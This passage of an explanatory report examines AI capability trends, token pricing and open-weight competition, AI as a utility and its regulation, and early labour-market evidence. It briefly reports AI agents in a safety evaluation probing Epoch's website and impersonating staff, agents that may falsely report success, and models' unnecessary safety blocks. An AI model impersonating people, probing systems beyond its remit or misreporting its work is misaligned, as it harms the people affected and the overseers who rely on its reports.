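None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and most can only go straight or bend upwards. Epoch was testing whether progress had sped up, and its result is consistent with steady growth, further acceleration or a future plateau, since an S-curve also accelerates in its early years.

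### How long trends last

In his essay, Alexander asked what to expect if we know nothing about why AI is improving. He answered with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. People usually date the current era of AI progress from 2019, so by May 2026 it had lasted seven years. He put the chance that it would end within the next two years at 22%.

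To derive this, let f be the fraction of the trend's total duration that has passed. The trend has lasted seven years so far, so its total duration is 7/f years. It will end within two more years if that total is less than nine, which means f is greater than 7/9. If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%. The same reasoning gives an even chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years.

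The figure assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. That is reasonable for Alexander's example of a stranger who comes across a geyser, but not for AI progress, because people started to ask how long it would last once it had become spectacular. A trend could be at its most spectacular soon after it begins or shortly before funding runs out.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. Neural networks began their modern run of success in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Counting from then, the trend was 14 years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a chance of 2/16, or about 13%. As Alexander words it, though, the rule predicts when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since it last did. Epoch found such a change when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, about 20 months before he wrote. Starting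 there gives about 54%, but the next change could also be a further acceleration.

The airspeed record shows how wrong the rule can be. By July 1976, the record had been rising for 70 years. Lindy's Law would have given only a 3% chance that it would stop rising within two years, but it had already stopped. One such case doesn't refute a rule that allows for exceptions, and Alexander says that understanding the process works better than applying the rule. An aircraft engineer in 1976 could have identified what was about to get difficult.

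He also lists forecasts of solar power and birth rates that repeatedly expected a levelling off that did not come. He chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so the examples can't show how often such predictions fail. His most useful point is that anyone who expects AI to level off soon should be able to say what will stop it. The 22% figure adds little to this argument, and a one-in-five chance of an early end is too large to ignore.

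### How the scale changes the shape

Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must eventually level off, even if the models taking it keep improving. Suppose every task on a test takes a person eight hours, and the best AI's time horizon, h hours, doubles every period. With β set to 1, METR's formula gives an expected score of h / (h + 8).

| Time horizon | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% |
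| 2 hours | 20% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 67% |
| 32 hours | 80% |
| 64 hours | 89% |

The scores lie exactly on a logistic curve, although the horizon grows at the same rate throughout. The inflection point comes when the horizon reaches eight hours, because the test's tasks are eight hours long. Someone who saw only the last three scores might conclude that AI progress was slowing.

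The Remote Labor Index will soon have this problem. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI can do real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. The best AI agent then managed 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but it can't grow another two and a half times because it is capped at 100%.

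The ratio of completed to failed projects, which has no upper limit, rose about 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. If it rose 27-fold again in the next 13 months, the score would reach 95%. Another 27-fold rise would add only about five points, bringing the score to 99.8%.

Time horizons have no such limit, but some tenfold increases in them are much easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

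This makes part of METR's trend less impressive, because the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 took place mostly in the easy stretch. But Fithian's correction doesn't explain the recent surge, in which the horizon grew another 18-fold in the 14 months to Opus 4.6. That growth was in a range where he found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that we can only say AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, if we have a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. No such scale exists for capability. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. If Lewis is right, whether AI capability "really" follows an S-curve has no answer, because the same history can be a straight line, an exponential or an S depending on the scale we choose.

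People can still answer narrower questions, such as what share of freelance projects AI can do or whether it can do a month's programming. These questions are also closer to what an employer wants to know.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Most of the acceleration Epoch measured was in programming and mathematics. AI companies now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best when software can check the attempts, for example by running a program's tests or verifying each line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

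If there is a ceiling on AI in mathematics, it is above the level of the best human mathematicians, which many people would have taken for the limit before the autumn of 2026. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other results from the same season, including hundreds of mathematical papers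 that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many with Lean proofs.

Results on open-ended work are much weaker. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

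In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index was a poor guide to which would be more useful for this work.

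The division between the two kinds of task isn't absolute. People, not software, judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet scores there rose very quickly. But those projects come with a client's instructions and a finished example to compare against, whereas Epoch's researchers often have to decide what is worth finding out.

AI companies' own records are another check on the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026 on how often agents succeed at their researchers' actual tasks. He estimated the time horizon at 80% success to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have given time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He argues that the gap between benchmark extrapolations and results on actual tasks is widening.

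He is persuasive about the level. METR had always said that its tasks are tidier than real ones, and that its human times are for people new to the job, so some gap was predictable, but not one of this size. The evidence on growth is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports these success rates for agents working alone:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
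| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam's slower growth rate is for tasks done at 80% success, so agents may be improving faster at work they sometimes manage than at work they do reliably. Some of the gain may also have come from researchers learning which tasks to give them.

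Success varied as much by kind of work as by task length, so a single curve for AI capability averages over these differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they still struggled with planning experiments and research judgment.

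### Compute, money and data

Capability depends on computing power, or compute, and on how efficiently AI companies use it. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, break the combined growth of the two over the past decade into three parts. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, spending on compute has grown about 2.5-fold, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives about 11-fold growth a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold.

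Growth in spending is the most certain of the three trends to slow. At 2.5-fold growth a year, an industry that spent $400 billion in the first year would have to spend $39 trillion in the sixth, about a third of the world's present annual output. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months instead of every three and a half. The curve would become less steep but not flatten, although methods might also improve more slowly, since researchers need compute to try out their ideas.

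Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Progress in AI capability sped up over the same period, so it doesn't simply follow the supply of chips.

More compute does not necessarily translate into capability at a fixed rate. If each further step in capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, increasing compute tenfold a year yields one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it will also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

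AI companies have used much of the good text on the internet, and for several years people have expected a shortage of data to stop progress. So far the companies have avoided this by having models generate their own training data, as AlphaZero did with chess. This is easiest where a computer can check the results, so a shortage would probably slow progress on open-ended work first, while progress in mathematics and programming continued.

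### AI doing AI research

The strongest reason to expect further acceleration is that AI now helps to improve AI. Even a small effect matters if it builds up. For example, capability could double in four months at first, then take slightly less time to double each time after that.

- If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months.
- If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and by month 40 the formula gives infinity.
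- If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months.

No real system reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect that something would slow the growth long before that, producing an S-curve. Nobody knows at what level the curve would flatten. Measuring whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder is therefore more informative than fitting another curve to past scores.

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Its main finding was that capabilities at the company had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Its researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute as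 the cause, according to *KI macht sich selber besser* on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the published version. Naam also points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, which is easier than leading. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. They considered more than training compute, so their finding and METR's could both be true.

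Progress also looks uneven in narrower experiments. In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, gained 1 to 1.5%, while older agents gained nothing. The contest's entrants had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so the easy gains were gone.

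METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study from that November in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a different training program with the help of an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI because the result can be scored by timing the program.

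Choosing which experiments to run is closer to the judgment that models lack. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

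That doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding that models can't design a useful evaluation, because in *TasteVal* somebody had already chosen the problem and a way of scoring progress on it, while METR's researchers were asking for a new idea that they would want to use themselves. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make substantial contributions on its own to the most important stages of training at Anthropic. As long as people have to choose the problems and do those stages, their speed limits how much faster the research can go.

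## Whether AI is being sold and regulated as a utility

Software companies already buy AI the way Altman plans to sell intelligence, "on a meter." They pay by the token, a small unit of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. A hundred tokens make about 75 words, according to an OpenAI conversion that the investment firm BOND uses. Most chatbot users instead use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee.

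### Paying by the token

Suppliers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best generally available model, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Willison (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller Chinese model, costs $0.14 and $0.27.

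Suppose that a hypothetical law firm wants a 1,500-word summary of a 75,000-word case file. The model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000.

| Model | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $0.08 | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.014 | $0.0005 | about $0.015 |

The cheaper model costs about a sixtieth as much. But a token is a poor unit for comparing suppliers, because a token from one model may do more work than a token from another, whereas a kilowatt-hour heats the same amount of water whoever generates it. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. If Fable wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its summary, the firm would pay for those too, and the bill would rise to $1.68.

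Researchers at Epoch AI measured the price of results instead of tokens. For five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

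American household electricity, by comparison, got about 5% cheaper each year between 1892 and 1973, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The comparison slightly favors AI, because the electricity figure is based on what households actually paid, while Epoch's figure assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score. Companies may also train models to do well on the tests. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

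Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at between fivefold and tenfold a year. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That is a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla's figure is lower partly because GPT-4's level of performance is no longer new. Epoch found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

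### Close substitutes, a few months late

A commodity needs close substitutes, not just falling prices. Computers got cheaper for decades, but Apple's customers kept paying more for its computers than other brands charged. In AI, close substitutes come mostly from companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Any firm with enough computers can then run the model or sell access to it.

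For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in early November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

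These scores may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions model makers can't see. Customers may also be unable to run an open model on their own machines. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so most firms would have to rent the model from a provider.

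OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models, comes closest to a commodity exchange for AI. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens companies use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Many developers signed up for OpenRouter because they wanted to switch easily, so the increase is weak evidence of how readily a bank or a hospital would change models.

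Even on OpenRouter, open models had about a fifth of the use but only 4% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to taz's *Report zu offenen KI-Modellen*. Closed models took the other 96%, and therefore earned about six times as much for the same amount of use.

At the law firm, for example, if a lawyer's time costs $200 an hour, five extra minutes correcting a bad summary cost about $17, so it makes no sense to save 87 cents by using the cheap model. A company with a million similar files and nobody checking each summary would pay $880,000 for the expensive model or about $15,000 for the cheap one, and might well choose the cheap one. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, still pays for the best closed model himself. He thinks the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible just as open models catch up on the old ones.

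The makers of the best models have also been cutting their prices. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives this as one reason open models threaten them less than it seems. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less than its predecessor. But *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices, $8 and $40, from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so customers can't save by switching between them.

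### The commodity trap and the way out of it

AI companies have good reason to avoid selling a commodity. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, argues that they will eventually earn very little from selling tokens. (Akash Kapur, of the think tank New America, is not related to Sayash Kapoor.) The argument relies on what economists call the Bertrand paradox. If two suppliers can each produce a million tokens for $2 and one charges $5, the other can take its customers by charging $4.90. The suppliers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2, which leaves little to pay for training models or building data centres.

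Selling more tokens at a thin margin wouldn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapur take an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and suppose that they want the money back in five years at a 5% profit margin:

annual revenue needed = investment ÷ 5 years ÷ 0.05

The lower figure gives $16 trillion a year and the higher one gives $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output. Airlines, which also have to fill expensive capacity, typically keep only 2 to 4% of their revenue as profit.

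Business software has escaped this trap and kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to copy it. After two years in a firm, an AI assistant will have accumulated the firm's documents, past conversations and working methods, and a rival's assistant would have to start again. Staff get used to one company's product and may forget how to do the work unaided. Some customers also grow attached to a model's manner, and protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. In the extreme case, every team has an AI "digital worker" that holds so much information about the organisation that the organisation can't stop using it.

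So far, lock-in to a single AI supplier is mostly a forecast. Mozilla reports that 73% of large enterprises use closed models and 57% use open ones, so at least 30% use both. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study from an economic consultancy, also found businesses using several AI suppliers, probably because they had been locked in to earlier software. Narayanan and Kapur themselves point out that much of a company's data sits in systems that AI companies don't control, and that OpenAI's attempt at an app store for customised chatbots failed. But they also explain why low switching costs today are weak evidence about the next decade. In cloud computing, renting a server also looked simple at first, but companies had difficulty when they wanted to move.

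### Built into search, phones and office software

An everyday utility doesn't need to be a commodity, as the smartphone shows. A columnist in the Greek newspaper To Vima argued around June 2024 that AI was already being "dial-toned", or hidden behind something simple, as automatic exchanges had hidden the telephone network behind a tone. Apple was putting AI into Siri, Google was putting it at the top of search results, and Microsoft was selling "Copilot+" PCs. In the columnist's view, people take a technology for granted once they stop marvelling at it and start complaining when it fails.

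Microsoft now includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. A company that already pays for the software seems to get the AI at no extra charge, so using it no longer requires a decision. Many people got a web browser the same way in the 1990s.

AI can also go unnoticed because people can't recognise it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but can identify those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Weiser's street sign goes unnoticed because its reader can rely on it, but a forged photograph that goes unnoticed misleads people, so it isn't an everyday utility.

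Personal agents will need much more of that kind of reliability. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for customers on more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them trust the agent to make important payments.

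An errand has many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the errand, its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 82% of its 20-step errands. At 99.9%, it finishes 98%. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so these figures are too low for some errands. Still, an American household typically loses power for only a few hours a year, so its electricity supply works more than 99.9% of the time.

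A power failure is obvious at once, but an AI agent that has booked the wrong day may report success. Users therefore have to check the booking, so they still notice AI in a way they don't notice electricity. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of retries, checks and human approval the "price of trust", and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

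In a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success was only about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. Agents can also fail in ways that no appliance does. In October 2026, during a safety evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data.

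People already take AI for granted where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see, as with video captions or suggested words on a phone keyboard. As of December 2026, they did not yet take personal agents for granted. They could begin to do so with errands that are easy to undo, such as reserving a table.

### Public AI and a duty to serve

No major government regulates AI the way it regulates water, with controlled prices and a duty to supply everyone, though some people have proposed doing so in part. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2023, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman suggested applying rules historically used for railways and telephones. Companies that control important parts of the AI industry would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and might not be allowed to compete with them. The professors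 also proposed publicly owned computing.

A few governments have tried to offer public alternatives to private AI suppliers. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. The same month, California passed a law to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. These projects are more like a public library than a water company, because they add a supplier without controlling the existing ones.

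The United States would probably need a new law to impose a duty to serve on AI companies. The reasoning that exempted broadband from common-carrier duties in 2025 applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot processes far more data for its users than a broadband connection does.

Such a duty would also conflict with safety. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable but fewer restrictions, and Anthropic sells it only to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A strict common carrier couldn't choose its customers this way. Narechania and Sitaraman's rules could allow exceptions for dangerous uses, but someone would have to decide which uses are dangerous, and at present the companies do.

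The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model more like a potentially dangerous product than a utility. Developers must document how they built their models, and those making the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. One of the Act's strongest penalties is to take a model off the market, whereas a water regulator's first duty is to maintain supply. The Act also doesn't set prices or oblige anyone to supply AI.

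To deal with lock-in, Narayanan and Kapur recommend more modest measures, namely common standards and a right for customers to take their data and settings to another supplier. They think governments should act before customers become dependent. They also note that competition authorities in Britain and the United States have mostly looked at chips and models, although dependence is more likely to develop in the products built on them. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar argues that regulation was the main thing that stopped railway and electricity companies from keeping more of the value they created. If he is right, AI companies may keep much more, since no similar regulation limits their prices.

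### Votes against data centres

American voters have had more say over AI data centres than over AI prices. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

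Farmers in the 1930s went to great lengths to get power lines because a farm without one had no electricity. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the local demand for power, and its residents can still use every chatbot they used before, because a data centre's customers can live anywhere. Votes against data centres are therefore weak evidence that voters want less AI, though AI could become more expensive if enough places reject them.

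The effect of data centres on household bills is a matter for regulators of electricity, the older utility. State commissions base electricity prices on costs, so households may end up paying for some of the new infrastructure a data centre needs. In July 2025, Ohio's commission decided that large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they ask for, even if they use less. Insull had used meters to charge customers for their peak demand for a similar reason.

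### Electricity doesn't choose

Electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, and it does nothing until a person switches something on. An AI agent looking for a flight decides which sites to search, how to weigh price against a long stopover, and when to stop looking. Another company's agent given the same request might buy a different ticket. Either company can also change its agent's behavior overnight, without the customer doing anything.

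AI models can also refuse requests. @IT reports that when the AI company Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The safeguards exist because a defender's request can look much like an attacker's. An electricity company supplies power without knowing whether a customer's computer is repairing a network or breaking into one. Anthropic says that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than its predecessor, so refusals may become less of a nuisance, but a model that never refused would also help attackers.

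The telephone is a better comparison than electricity here, because for decades human operators decided whose call to connect first and could listen in. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, patented an automatic exchange in 1891, reportedly because he suspected operators of sending his customers to a competitor. Google also decides which of millions of pages appear first in its search results, and in 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. People came to use both telephones and search engines without thinking, so a service that makes choices can still become an everyday utility.

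Regulating those choices is harder with an agent. Automatic telephone exchanges took away the operator's discretion, and callers lost little they wanted, but an agent needs discretion to choose someone's flight. The law on search is a closer model, since it lets Google rank pages but not abuse its position to favour its own services. Another possible model is the law on brokers and lawyers, who often have to put a client's interests first and disclose conflicts. Narayanan and Kapur say that customers may judge some AI work as they judge a lawyer's, by reputation, because they can't tell how good it was even afterwards. A search engine shows a list of results, but someone whose agent buys a flight may see only the ticket and never learn about a cheaper one.

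## What AI has done so far to work, politics and relationships

Most of the evidence on AI's effects concerns chatbots that draft, explain and advise, because few people yet let an AI agent make choices for them. The evidence is strongest for work, because payroll and tax records cover millions of people, and weakest for relationships, where researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel.

### Which tasks people give to AI

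Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher showed each worker in their survey the ten most important tasks in the worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those AI helped with. In their paper for Equitable Growth, they report that AI use was highest for reading technical documents, at 61% of the people who do that task. None of the respondents who drove trucks or collected specimens from patients used AI for those tasks.

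Before such surveys existed, economists mostly relied on exposure scores, which predict where AI could help. One well-known set counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a person's productivity at it. Bick and colleagues tested six of these scores. The best explained 53% of the variation in AI use between occupations, and the worst explained almost none.

The best-known scores overestimated AI use in some kinds of job and underestimated it in others. Based on the scores, 54% of receptionists would use AI, but 8% did. For construction equipment operators, the prediction was 20% and the actual figure was 61%. (Figures for individual occupations are rough because some had only a few dozen respondents.) Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers have to follow fixed procedures, while people such as equipment operators have more freedom to decide how they work.

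Occupation explains only 18% of the differences between individual workers, so even a perfect score for each occupation would miss most of the variation. The task a person is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44%.

These figures matter for the economy because a tool's effect depends on use as well as on what the tool can do. In the economists' simple model:

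gain in productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they use it)

If writing reports is 5% of all work, 60% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive, the gain for the whole economy is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.6%. A better model that doubled its users' productivity would add only 0.4% if just 8% of the people who write reports used it.

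So far this is a change in tasks. The same people mostly write the same reports for the same employers.

### Productivity

American industries where more workers use AI have had faster productivity growth since late 2022, relative to their pre-pandemic trends. Bick and four colleagues reported for the St. Louis Fed that industries with AI use ten percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth by the third quarter of 2025. They found a similar pattern across European countries and industries, and no clear link between AI use and job gains or losses.

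The link between AI use and productivity may not be causal, since AI may have spread fastest in industries that were already speeding up. A rough calculation suggests this caution is justified. If every ten-percentage-point rise in AI use added 2.9 points to productivity, the 43% of American workers using AI in early 2026 would have added more than 12 points in under three years. Output per hour in American business grew by less than 10% over that time from all causes, and AI users' own estimates of time saved come to about 2% of all working hours.

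Economists made a similar mistake when they credited computers with raising wages. Krueger found in 1993 that American workers who used a computer earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a gap of about the same size in Germany between workers who used pencils and those who didn't. Employers had given both tools to people who were already better paid, so the gaps weren't evidence that the tools raised pay.

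### The dispute over first jobs

The most contested evidence is about people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

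Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and starting pay barely changed. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and programmers, so a slump in the technology industry doesn't fully explain it. It is widest in occupations where people ask the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them rather than help with them. This last finding comes closest to showing that AI is the cause, but it depends on sorting chats by occupation. Bick and colleagues found that such sorting is unreliable because the software usually has no information about the user's job. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

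Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other reasons for doubt themselves:

- The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when they allow for how many graduates each occupation employs.
- Exposed occupations boomed for the young during the pandemic. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.
- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but about two in a much broader government survey, which is small enough to be chance.

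Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in Denmark. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, and ruled out any effect on pay or hours larger than 1% (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The newer version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), uses records up to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2%.

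Employment of young workers in Denmark had also weakened in occupations exposed to AI. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers more than others did. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it should have cut back more.

This is a more direct test than the American one, though it could still miss an effect. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may put off hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year. An agency that uses AI may take customers from one that doesn't, and the jobs would then disappear at the agency without AI. The Danish records also stop before AI agents became common.

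Later studies have not settled the matter. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) finds from American government records that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell as soon as ChatGPT came out. The timing casts doubt on ChatGPT as the cause, because hardly any employer could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the fall in employment. Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026) describes a similar drop in permanent contracts in France. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports conflicting results from Germany's ifo Institute and Eurofound, an EU agency.

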